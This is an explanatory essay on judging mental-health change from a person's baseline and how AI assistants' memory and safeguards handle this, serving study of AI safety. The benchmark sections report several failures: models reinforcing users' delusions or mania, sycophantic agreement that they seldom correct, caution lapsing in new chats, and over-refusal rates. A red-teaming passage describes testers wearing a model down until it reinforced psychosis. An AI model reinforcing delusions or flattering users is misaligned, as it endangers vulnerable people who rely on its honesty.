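# Judging change from a person's baseline when an AI assistant has little history of them

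## How clinicians use a person's usual state, and what an assistant can see of it

Clinicians often recognise mental illness by how far a person has moved from their baseline, which is their usual state and how much it normally varies from day to day. A general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT mostly does not know this baseline. Suppose an assistant receives a six-hundred-word message at ten to three in the morning. The message has no paragraph breaks, jumps from a business idea to a quarrel with a sister to a theory of music, and ends with the writer saying that they feel magnificent and not at all tired. It would not concern the friends of a nightclub promoter who keeps these hours and has written like this for as long as they have known her. The same message from a bookkeeper who usually sends two tidy lines before dinner would worry his friends enough to call him in the morning.

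Suppose two people who usually write differently send the same message. A reader who judges the message's level compares it with the range found in people in general (the population norm) and reaches the same verdict for both people. A reader who judges change compares it with what each person usually writes and reaches different verdicts. A single message doesn't show whether it is unusual because its author's usual state differs from other people's (between-person variation) or because the author has moved away from their own usual state (within-person variation).

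Psychologists who test older people face the same problem when they interpret a score, which reflects both how able the person was at their peak and how much they have lost since. Dykiert, Der and colleagues (2016) point out in *Why is Mini-Mental state examination performance correlated with estimated premorbid cognitive ability?* that someone who never scored high and has lost nothing can get the same low score as someone who was once very able and has declined.

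### Where the diagnosis is itself a change

Some conditions are defined partly by a change from the person's usual state. Hypomania, a milder form of mania, requires at least four days of elevated, expansive or irritable mood with increased energy, present for most of the day, plus at least three of seven further symptoms. Coryell (2026), in *Bipolar Disorders*, lists these symptoms from DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's current diagnostic manual. Some are worded as comparisons, such as a decreased need for sleep and more talk than usual.

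*Bipolar disorders in ICD-11* (Angst, Ajdacic-Gross and Rössler, 2020) describes two further conditions in the manual. There must be an unequivocal change in functioning that is uncharacteristic of the person, and other people must be able to observe it. The paper describes DSM-5, but the text revision kept that edition's core bipolar criteria and durations, according to the review *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*. The wording in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, is looser. The shift from the usual range of mood and behaviour would be "apparent to people who know the individual well", which excludes an interviewer meeting the person for the first time.

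Mild hypomania can bring energy, creativity, confidence and unusual social ease, as Coryell notes. Many people are like that all year round, so without the comparison these clauses require, the criteria would count some people's ordinary temperament as hypomania.

How strictly the comparison is worded may also matter a good deal. Angst and colleagues applied both definitions to 475 people from a long-running cohort study in Zurich. Forty-eight met the ICD-11 definition of a hypomanic episode and 15 met the DSM-5 definition, but only 10 met both. The wording on change does not explain the whole gap, since DSM-5 also requires an extra symptom when the mood is only irritable, and the analysis does not separate the two effects. For full mania the counts were close, at 29 and 25. That fits with the fact that severe impairment, psychotic features or admission to hospital make an episode manic,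 and a stranger can often see all of these.

WTCS Pressbooks' *Basic Concepts of Bipolar Disorders* describes a depressive episode as at least two weeks of symptoms that mark a noticeable change from the person's typical functioning.

Delirium is the clearest case of clinicians comparing a person with their usual state. It is a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness that physical illness, surgery or drugs can bring on, and it is most familiar in older hospital patients. The Carlat Report's *DSM-5-TR Delirium Diagnostic Criteria* (2023) gives an onset of hours to a few days and a severity that typically fluctuates during the day. The full criterion, reproduced in GPnotebook's *DSM-5 criteria for delirium*, also requires "a change from baseline attention and awareness". MacLullich (2026), in *The 4AT Manual*, calls this clause the working core of the definition. Delirium and dementia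 can look identical at a single bedside meeting, but they differ in speed of onset, which is days for delirium and months or years for dementia. MacLullich also writes that one familiar reason staff miss delirium is that they assume an older person with dementia is "always like this", so a wrong baseline can hide an illness just as a missing one can.

### Signs that need no baseline

A listener can act on a person's statement that they intend to kill themselves without knowing how that person usually talks. Public lists of suicide warning signs largely separate signs like this from changes in a person's usual behaviour, though they do not describe the distinction in terms of a baseline. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Warning Signs* reserves its call for immediate action for signs such as talking about wanting to die, searching for ways to do it, saying farewell to family and a recent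 attempt. Its separate group of behavioural signs consists largely of changes, including withdrawal from activities the person once enjoyed, major shifts in sleep and increased alcohol use. SPRC's *Warning Signs of Suicide* likewise lists what a person talks about under one heading and "changes in their usual behavior" under another.

The division is not perfectly clean, because a person's history can make a plain statement more urgent. NIMH's *Warning Signs of Suicide* (2025) urges people to get help as soon as possible if any sign applies, particularly if the behaviour is new or has recently increased. SPRC also applies the point about newness to thoughts and feelings. Neither list treats a long history of such statements as a reason to ignore the latest one.

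### What a clinician does with a stranger

Emergency department staff often see patients whose baseline nobody on duty knows. They have ways to cope with this, most of which are built into the 4AT, a two-minute bedside test for delirium. Scores run from 0 to 12, and 4 or more means possible delirium. One of the four items scores 4 by itself if the patient's alertness, thinking or other mental function has changed or fluctuated over the past two weeks. According to the 4AT user guide, assessors can learn this from their own knowledge of the patient, ward staff, the family doctor's letter, case notes or carers. Informants, who know the patient and can say whether they have changed, are often absent. The guide cites studies in which a quarter of patients arriving at hospital had none. Other patients have informants who rarely see them or whose own memory is failing.

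MacLullich and colleagues therefore designed the test so that staff can score it without waiting for information about the patient's usual state. Clearly abnormal alertness scores 4 by observation alone. A patient too drowsy or inattentive to attempt either of the two short cognitive tests scores 2 for each, for a total of 4. The design goes back to an audit in Edinburgh in 2010, when a nurse using an older tool came back from her first patient within two minutes. The tool could not score him because he could not answer the opening questions, although he was the kind of patient the audit was meant to find.

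The 4AT raises more false alarms among people with severe dementia, because they may fail both of its cognitive tests on an ordinary day. A test that doesn't use a baseline is wrong most often about people whose usual state is already far from the norm, and the nightclub promoter is in a similar position.

Under the guide, an assessor who knows only that a drowsy patient was living independently last week should score the change as recent, even without an informant. Where staff cannot tell delirium from dementia, NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for the health service in England, advises them to manage the delirium first. It also recommends checking everyone in hospital or long-term care for recent changes at least daily, and having people at risk looked after by staff who are familiar to them. In the two cohort studies reported in *Delirium is more common and associated with worse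 outcomes in Parkinson's disease*, researchers combined observation, standardised tests and accounts from informants and hospital staff to establish an acute change. They screened patients for up to five consecutive days where possible and sent doubtful cases to an expert panel.

Psychiatric assessment depends heavily on asking questions. Coryell warns that some patients who come in depressed have had hypomania or mania before but don't mention it unless asked specifically. Coryell adds that relatives are more likely to supply revealing details, such as spending sprees. People in a manic episode tend to believe they are in their best mental state, which limits what they can report about themselves. Clinicians are advised to ask every patient about suicide, gently but directly.

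### Estimating a state that nobody recorded

When no record exists of a patient's ability before an illness (their premorbid ability), a psychologist can also estimate it from a skill that the illness tends to spare. This method is the closest clinical precedent for what an assistant might try. The National Adult Reading Test (NART) asks people to read aloud fifty words that break the usual rules of English spelling. A reader who has never seen the word "pint" will rhyme it with "mint". Knowing many such words suggests a large vocabulary and high ability earlier in life, and this knowledge tends to last after memory and speed have begun to decline.

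The NART estimates earlier ability well in healthy people. *Two Cheers for the Cognitive Irregulars* reports a correlation of 0.72 between NART scores at age 77 and scores on an intelligence test the same people took at 11.

Dykiert and colleagues proposed a personal threshold for the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point screening test on which a score below 24 is often treated as a sign of possible dementia. They studied 1,024 people aged about 70 whose scores from a 1947 Scottish school test had survived. Scores on the examination correlated at 0.40 with intelligence at age 11, so a test meant to detect decline was partly measuring childhood ability. They suggest predicting each person's score from how well they read, and looking closer if the actual score is four or more points lower, which was true of only 1.5% of the group. This gives the usual cut-off for someone of average ability,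 but the threshold rises to 26 for the very best readers, even though that score would ordinarily be reassuring.

The method fails when the illness affects the skill being tested. *Irregular word reading as a marker of semantic decline in Alzheimer's disease* (Marier, Dadar and colleagues, 2024) compared reading errors in about two thousand people on an American version of the test. Healthy participants made 9.1 errors on average, people with early mild cognitive impairment 12.0, people with late mild cognitive impairment 12.9, and people with Alzheimer's disease 16.5. The test may therefore underestimate these patients' earlier ability and make their decline look smaller than it is. An assistant that guesses at someone's usual state from their writing runs the same risk, and probably a greater one, because talkativeness and racing thoughts are symptoms of mania and will show up in that writing.

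### What the assistant has to go on

Assistants already have to make such judgements. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to potential signs of delusion or mania and to watch for indirect signals of suicide risk. The way the company has set up the assistant determines what it can compare those signs with.

In a stateless session, an assistant has nothing from earlier conversations. It sees only the current conversation and perhaps the time. A long conversation provides a little history, so if someone is calm at nine and frantic by midnight, the assistant can see the change without a stored record. The bookkeeper's message has no earlier messages to compare it with, so the assistant can't see a change there.

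With persistent memory, the system stores facts and summaries from earlier conversations and shows them to the assistant in later ones. The assistant might then know that the user is a bookkeeper with two children. Whether it also knows how he usually writes or when he usually sleeps depends on what the system stored.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrower feature that OpenAI has added, called safety summaries. These are short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk. They are kept apart from ordinary memory and currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it added them because a later conversation can look benign to a model that lacks the earlier one. The notes still don't provide a baseline, because they record when someone was in danger and nothing about an ordinary week.

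The third possibility is an inferred user model, which is the assistant's own estimate of who the user is and how they are doing, based on what they write rather than on questions anyone asked them. It can form within a single session or build on memory, and the assistant can produce a guess even if nobody has told it anything about the person's usual state.

Under all of these arrangements, an assistant in a typed conversation lacks most of what a clinician at the bedside uses. It cannot see the person's face, hear how fast they are talking, or ask a relative about them. A message sent at 2:50 a.m. shows that its author was awake then, but not whether they slept until noon or have not slept since Sunday. The assistant also cannot be sure that only one person uses the account, since the bookkeeper may have a teenage son who knows the password.

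### How good is an alarm?

Any method of spotting illness can miss people who are ill or flag people who are not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the illness whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. QxMD's *4AT (Rapid Clinical Test for Delirium)* gives pooled figures of 88% for both.

To judge how far to trust a positive result, a nurse needs the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, which neither figure gives. It depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people or conversations being tested. Delirium affects at least one in seven adults in general hospitals, according to MacLullich. Acute suicide risk is far rarer among the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT. When a condition is rare, nearly all the people tested don't have it, so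 even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than true ones.

### Four views

Designers could have an assistant respond to the bookkeeper's message in any of four ways. It could judge the present conversation alone and act on the signs that need no baseline, even though it would miss some quieter changes. It could keep a history, as a family doctor does. It could infer the person's usual state from a few messages, much as the reading test estimates earlier ability from fifty words. Or it could ask the person what is usual for them, or have them ask someone who knows them.

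The disagreement is partly about facts. A history is of little use if a reliable baseline takes more observations than most users ever supply. It is worth building only if comparing people with themselves detects illness that a population norm would miss. Supporters of all four views have to consider how often an alarm would be right, since a false one could flag someone who had only stayed up late. A record detailed enough to show that a person has changed also reveals their moods and nighttime habits, and it has to be stored somewhere that other people might gain access to it.

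## The view that the present conversation is enough

The main argument for building assistants that judge only the present conversation is that some warning signs, such as a stated intention to die, can be recognized without a baseline. An assistant that responds well to these signs, even in someone it has never met, has covered the situations where a mistake is most likely to lead to a death. Judging only the present conversation also requires no record of anyone's moods or sleeping hours that could be leaked.

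NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Her parents had known her all her life and could compare her with her usual self. In the autumn of 2024 they knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but they put it down to her job search because they didn't know what she had plainly told the chatbot. One case can't establish how often people are this open with chatbots.

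A history can also give false reassurance, as when hospital staff attribute a patient's delirium to their dementia. An assistant with a stored note that a user is writing a novel about suicide could similarly assume that a message about the user's own suicidal thoughts is for the novel.

Nor does judging one conversation rule out noticing change, at least when the conversation is a long one.

### Training, instructions and a banner

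In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, described its safeguards, which combine training, written instructions and a separate detector. All three work on the conversation in progress. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for appropriate responses. The company works out what is appropriate from people's stated preferences and its own thinking about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts.

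The written instructions are in the system prompt, which Anthropic publishes and Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. Versions from late 2025 cover users who may have symptoms of mania, psychosis or dissociation without realising it. They direct Claude to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, share its concern openly, and suggest that the person talk to a professional or someone they trust. Claude is also meant to stay alert for problems that become clear only as a conversation develops.

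Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public statement of the principles behind its training, suggests that when Claude cannot identify a person, it can imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. For the message sent at ten to three in the morning, that group includes both the nightclub promoter and the bookkeeper. A friendly question about sleep would do the promoter little harm and might help the bookkeeper, whereas a confident warning about mania would be wrong for the promoter. This is a practical use of the population norm, and it gives both of them the same reply.

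The detector is a classifier, a separate model that reads a conversation and labels it. Anthropic's version scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. Anthropic did not build it to detect mania or psychosis, so Claude has to detect those itself.

According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the user can dismiss the banner, and nothing happens to their account whether or not they use the resources. The company says it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone, and by that reasoning a false alarm does little harm. Once the banner has appeared, it doesn't appear again for about two hours, so even this arrangement depends on a very short memory. If the person gets worse during those two hours, Claude has to raise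 the matter in its own reply.

### What the company's tests found

Anthropic ran its December 2025 tests without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's own tendencies. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 also refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. Both models rarely failed when given a single message with no history, which is the situation this view has to handle.

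The models scored lower in longer conversations. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios, the smaller Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, and Opus 4.1 in 56%. The scores were lower partly because these scenarios also tested whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing.

For 2026, *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 94% on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Opus 4.6. (A system card is the report a company publishes on a model's tests.) The notes link the improvement to updated graders, which test for referral to crisis services and for concerns about the role the AI takes on. Scores from before and after such a change are not on the same scale, so these figures don't show that Opus 4.6 was much worse than Opus 4.5, which scored 86%, or that Mythos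 Preview then made up the difference.

Later cards mostly compare each model with the one before. In June, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. In July, Anthropic rated Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports mental health results level with Opus 5's. So the large gains came between Opus 4.1 and the spring of 2026, and a new model can still do worse than its predecessor.

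It is somewhat unclear how much the system prompt helps. Anthropic found that its safety instructions improved Mythos 5.1's behaviour on Claude.ai. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, compared consumer apps with the bare models that developers use and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their resource banners. These findings can both be right, since Transluce looked at several companies and a wider set of behaviours, but its comparison makes the banner look more important than the instructions.

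### What outside researchers found

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 tested many companies' models on conversations in which someone is at risk. In both, models usually recognised that something was wrong but did too little about it.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models on the same 200 patients, each played by the language model GPT-4o in a conversation of up to 20 turns. In 160 of the cases, the patient faced a risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several at once, and the risk could emerge indirectly or grow during the conversation. GPT-4o also marked the transcripts, and its marks matched the consensus of a clinician panel on 94.2% of items, compared with 89.4% agreement among the clinicians themselves.

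The average score was 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement and 79.9 on risk exploration, which covers whether a model seeks the information it needs to understand the danger. Risk exploration scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score on the two measures, 96.1. A warm and correct reply that never finds out whether the person has a plan would score well on clinical judgement but badly on risk exploration.

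When two of the clinicians rated the severity of a patient's suicide risk from the same transcript, they chose the same level only 65.7% of the time. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes research on three major chatbots, which did well on questions at the very low and very high ends of risk but were inconsistent in between. The present conversation seems to be good evidence that someone is in danger, but weaker evidence of how severe the danger is.

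*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is a study from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. It appears to be the study behind the TIME report *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician settled a list of things a good reply should do, about ten on average, weighted by importance. A language model drafted these lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the draft items and added 1,731 more. Three language models then marked the replies of 25 leading models by majority vote.

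The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' reference replies met 98.7%. Models scored high wherever they only had to hold back, with a median of 94.5% on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% on not moralising. The median fell to 70.3% on giving usable resources and 46.0% on de-escalation.

In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model had fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step that the clinician wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of these replies did offer some route to human help, but in 5.5% of these conversations the model never offered one.

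This gives some support to the view that the present conversation is enough. Years of stored history would not fix a model that recognises a crisis but then fails to name a helpline. Better training might, since the leading model scored 74.6% on de-escalation, far above the median.

Neither benchmark, however, can show what an assistant misses when it lacks a person's history, because the danger in both was written into the conversation itself. K-Bench has no risk category for mania or psychosis, and almost all of the longer DistressBench conversations contain just three messages from the user, which leaves little room for the user to change.

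In August 2026, Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. None of the companies needed a record of users' usual behavior to reduce these rates.

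The remaining failures often came when a model treated someone's situation as a task. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing even when details suggested the writing was about the user's own suicide. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, says in *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) that models "aren't great at detecting that". The conversation contains the evidence in such cases, but a reader has to put the details together.

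### Measuring change inside one conversation

An assistant can look for change without any stored history by using the person's early messages as a baseline. Suppose a classifier gives each message a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles delusional writing, and let *b* be the average score of the person's first few messages. A level monitor raises an alarm when *s* passes a fixed threshold, say 0.8, while a change monitor uses *s* − *b* or the slope of a line through all the scores so far. If a user's scores climb from 0.2 to 0.6, only the change monitor would raise an alarm. It would miss a user who starts at 0.85 and stays there, whom the level monitor would catch.

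Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, built a score of this kind. They trained a simple classifier on 3,000 Reddit posts, half of them from forums where people describe paranoia, hallucinations or feelings of unreality. The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a text belongs with the posts from those forums. The classifier's accuracy on posts outside its training data was 93%, with both kinds of post weighted equally.

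The researchers then created each simulated user by giving a small language model five old posts by a real Reddit user and having it reply in that person's style. One group was based on 1,166 people who had each posted at least a hundred times in the forums on psychosis-like experiences. A comparison group was based on people with similar writing habits who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. Each simulated user talked to GPT-5 or one of two smaller models for 34 turns, and the classifier scored every turn.

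In the first group, the score rose by about 0.02 a turn on average with all three models. In the comparison group, it fell by a little over 0.01 a turn. So a trend can show up within one conversation, without any earlier record. The score also averaged about 0.74 in the first group and 0.37 in the comparison group, so a monitor with a fixed threshold could have distinguished many of them without measuring any change.

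The researchers then made one change, giving the assistant the score of the user's latest message at each turn. The upward trend became a downward one, with slopes between −0.017 and −0.019, as the assistant's replies grew more cautious and stopped elaborating on the user's premises. The assistant received the current score, not the trend. On this evidence, an assistant may not need to measure change to respond better, which supports the case for judging the conversation as it stands.

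These conversations were between language models, though, and nobody's beliefs were at stake. Shimgekar and colleagues call them stress tests and make no clinical claims. A model told to write like someone who posts about unreality may drift towards that subject because of the instruction. The score may also respond partly to topic. It fell in the same band as two authors' hand ratings of individual turns 76% of the time.

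### When the assistant causes the change

The reversal complicates the use of early turns as a baseline. The simulated users were built the same way in both conditions, and only the information given to the assistant differed. If that was enough to turn a rise into a fall, then the assistant's replies contributed heavily to the rise. Shimgekar and colleagues give examples of how this might happen. In one, a person doubts that the world is real, and the assistant mentions that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories. Each reply of this kind is defensible by itself, but thirty of them may together shift what a person believes.

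A clinician who finds a patient more agitated at the end of an interview than at the start would wonder whether the interview caused it. Similarly, a rising score in a chat could mean that the person is becoming ill or that the assistant has been encouraging them, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. The difference may not matter much for the assistant's next reply, since it should stop encouraging the belief in either case. It matters more for the assistant's conclusions about the person, who might return to their usual state an hour after closing the app.

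It also means the assistant is judging a conversation it has helped to spoil. Anthropic tested this by taking real conversations in which users of older Claude models had described mental health struggles, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and having newer models continue them from the middle. A model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

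Flattery was much harder to correct. In a similar test on a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been telling users what they wanted to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, did so in 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. Even so, the gap between 91% and 10% suggests that a model recovers far better when a user is openly in distress than when it has been agreeing too much, and agreeing too much is more likely to lead a user into a delusion.

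Very long conversations may be worse still. Rein and colleagues collected 20 transcripts of about 40 exchanges each, in which people deliberately tried to wear down one of Google's smaller models. Eighteen ended with at least one recorded violation, and ten included the reinforcement of psychosis. Determined testers don't behave like ordinary users, so no one should expect these rates in everyday use. The results do suggest using a separate classifier for the noticing, since it wrote none of the replies and has no earlier position to stay consistent with.

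### When a new conversation begins

Early messages are a poor baseline for someone who is already unwell when they open the chat. A bookkeeper who hasn't slept since Sunday will write in the same racing way from his first message to his last, so comparing his later messages with his earlier ones will show no change.

The more serious objection is that the danger may outlast the conversation. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) in January and February of that year, using accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. Claude did well within a single chat. It tended to remember earlier signs of distress when a later question would have looked innocent by itself, and it held its position when testers pushed back.

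That caution often did not carry over into a new chat. After testers had given clear signs of suicidal thinking and received careful replies, Claude could be much less guarded in the next conversation. Turning memory on did not reliably help. Claude remembered other things from earlier chats but had gaps on safety topics. It also kept a background profile that each user could edit or delete. Common Sense Media considers that control a real benefit for privacy, but one that makes teenagers somewhat less safe.

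The assessment gives examples, not rates, and Anthropic has since replaced the models it tested. The result still damages the view, which relies on people in crisis saying that they are. These testers had said so explicitly, but in the previous chat, so the models lacked information that a friend would have kept in mind the next day.

The result is also a problem for people who favour persistent memory, because memory was available in some of these tests and the caution still lapsed. Storing a history is of little use here unless the system keeps the facts that bear on safety and the assistant acts on them. OpenAI built its safety summaries to address this.

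Someone who thinks the present conversation is enough could accept a short-lived note of that kind and still reject a full baseline, arguing that slow change is rarer than open crisis. That claim is doubtful. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies, so there is little data on slower change to compare them with. Outside chatbots, slow change is probably the more common of the two, because depressive episodes are much more common than suicide attempts.

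The reply works better as a claim about priorities. When a user is openly in crisis, the risk of death is most immediate and the assistant has the best evidence, yet the benchmarks show that models still handle these cases imperfectly. A company with limited resources could reasonably start there.

That still misses people who never write anything that would be alarming from most people. Someone sliding into depression may send shorter and flatter messages over two months, each of them unremarkable. Someone in a first episode of hypomania may just seem lively and full of plans. A delusion can grow over thirty short chats that all begin calmly. The problem is smaller for the promoter, who is well, but an assistant that doesn't remember her will ask about her sleep every time she writes at ten to three, however often she has explained her job.

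## The view that assistants should keep a history across conversations

Supporters of a stored history argue that in a slow decline, no single message would worry a stranger, but the whole series would. They say an assistant that starts afresh with every chat never sees that series. A family doctor who sees a patient four times in a winter can notice that the patient is a little worse each time, even if no visit calls for urgent action.

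In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues at Google (2026) set out the argument for keeping a history across conversations. They contrast a user who refers to depressive thoughts in a single session with one who refers to them more often from session to session. They also suggest that a user who mentions signs of mental health trouble ten times in one conversation may only be curious about the subject, while the same ten mentions spread over ten weekly sessions could point to a more dangerous pattern.

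That example understates the risk in its first case, since ten such remarks in one evening could also come from someone in acute crisis. But it does show why a history needs dates. Suppose a classifier gives the ten remarks severity scores that climb steadily from 0.10 to 0.55. The scores rise by 0.05 per message in both cases, but one user has worsened within an hour and the other by 0.05 a week for over two months. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model may judge elapsed time by the amount of text, and they cite research in which models reasoned poorly about time even when they had the exact times.

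Their paper argues for a programme of research and includes no experiment that tests whether following trends finds people who are ill. Private companies own most of the long-running records such an experiment would need.

### How persistent memory works

Companies rarely describe their memory systems in full, but outsiders have learned a good deal about them by probing. For *Remembering Is Not Enough*, a study led from Georgia Tech, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used outsiders' accounts to build a similar system, and they describe each step.

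At the end of a conversation, the assistant can add facts about the user to a store or remove old ones. An allowlist of the kinds of fact worth keeping screens out incidental remarks. The system dates each entry and also keeps a short, dated summary of each recent conversation.

When the user returns, the system assembles a packet of notes for the assistant to read with the new message. The packet can hold at most 6,144 tokens, or about 4,500 words. User facts get 800 tokens, summaries of past sessions get 2,500, and each topic's history gets 500. The packet always includes the latest summary, followed by up to four older ones. If the packet is too long, the system drops the oldest summaries first. It cuts each topic's history to the first entry, one from the middle and the two most recent.

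ChatGPT's memory has moved from a list of notes towards a summary that the system keeps rewriting. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and mostly on a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws on many past chats. A stronger version became the basis of ChatGPT's memory in mid-2026. It revises notes as time passes, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went.

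OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when past context seems likely to improve the answer. Users can correct or delete what it remembers, but deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. Someone who wants the assistant to forget a bad week may have to delete both the chats and the memories.

ChatGPT has become better at recall. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores, which rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate as time passes. Judging a trend depends most on staying accurate over time, and ChatGPT still fails about a quarter of those tests. OpenAI's examples of these tests involve trips and takeaway dinners, where a mistake about time is easier to spot than in an account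 of someone's mood.

### What the memory leaves out

Suppose the bookkeeper has used an assistant with this kind of memory since January. By June its notes might cover his job, his two children, the quarrel with his sister and an idea for a business. These notes would help the assistant write him a better letter to his sister, but they would be much less help in judging whether the message he sent at 2:50 a.m. was unusual for him.

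Much of the evidence for that judgement disappears when the system turns conversations into notes. A note that he sleeps badly looks the same whether he has mentioned it once or twelve times. A dated summary shows which day he wrote but may not show that he wrote at noon. The model writes the summaries in its own words, so a summary of his two tidy lines may read much like a summary of his six hundred unbroken words. An allowlist that screens out incidental remarks will probably also screen out "up late again", which means little by itself but a good deal when he says it for the fifth time in a week.

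The largest gap in the stored history is ordinary days. A system that stores what is notable is unlikely to record a Tuesday when the user asked about a spreadsheet and went to bed, yet a baseline consists mainly of days like that. The problem is worse if the packet drops old summaries first, because the assistant then loses its record of how he was in January when it needs that record for comparison.

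These omissions follow from the designers' goals for the memory. OpenAI judges its memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current, and none of those goals requires a record of what someone is usually like. The original chats generally stay in the account until the user deletes them, so a company could use them to calculate the user's typical hours, message lengths and gaps between conversations.

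Two specialised systems come closer to keeping the history needed for a baseline. *MACBT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that supports therapists who treat depression by helping patients examine habitual errors in thinking, such as seeing everything as total success or total failure. For each error, the system stores the type, the remark that revealed it, a severity from 1 to 5 and how well the patient responded to treatment. Before the next session, it ranks the errors by a priority score, *P* = α*r* + β*f* + γ*s*, where *r*, *f* and *s* are recency, frequency and severity and the Greek letters are weights. It therefore retains frequency, which a general assistant's notes lose. But it is still a record of symptoms, with no entry for a good week, and the researchers tested it only on simulated patients.

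In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot a personal baseline from a ring that measures sleep, heart rate and activity. The system archives about 160 measurements a day. For each one, a fixed rule compares the value from the day before the session, *x*, with the mean of all the person's earlier days, *m*. It reports the change as 100 × (*x* − *m*)/*m* per cent and labels any change under 5% stable. The chatbot never reads the measurements directly. It receives the result as a plain sentence, so it doesn't have to do the arithmetic or keep track of the dates.

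Even this is only half of a baseline, because the rule ignores how much a person normally varies. Someone who averages seven hours of sleep but varies by an hour from night to night would constantly exceed the 5% mark, while the same one-hour change in a very regular sleeper might be the first sign of trouble.

The researchers tried the system for four weeks with 60 adults, half of whom used a chatbot that remembered only past conversations. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't assign participants randomly, and they excluded anyone who reported a psychiatric diagnosis. The study shows that a chatbot can carry a baseline from one session to the next, but it doesn't establish whether that would reveal an episode of illness.

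### Notes kept for safety

In May 2026, OpenAI announced its safety summaries, which are temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them only in rare cases. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. The announcement doesn't give the exact trigger or the number of days ChatGPT takes a note into account.

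OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk situations spread over several conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These gains matter because Common Sense Media found that Claude's caution often lapsed when a teenager opened a new chat.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, and a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to about 42% or from 60% to about 83%. The company had also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the notes. It built the tests from difficult cases, which are useful for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how often the notes help in everyday use.

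The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The average accuracy score doesn't show how many notes contain a serious mistake, and an assistant that sees only the note may have no way to catch one. If a user had been asking about a friend's suicide attempt, a note that attributed the attempt to the user would serve them badly. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and those written without them.

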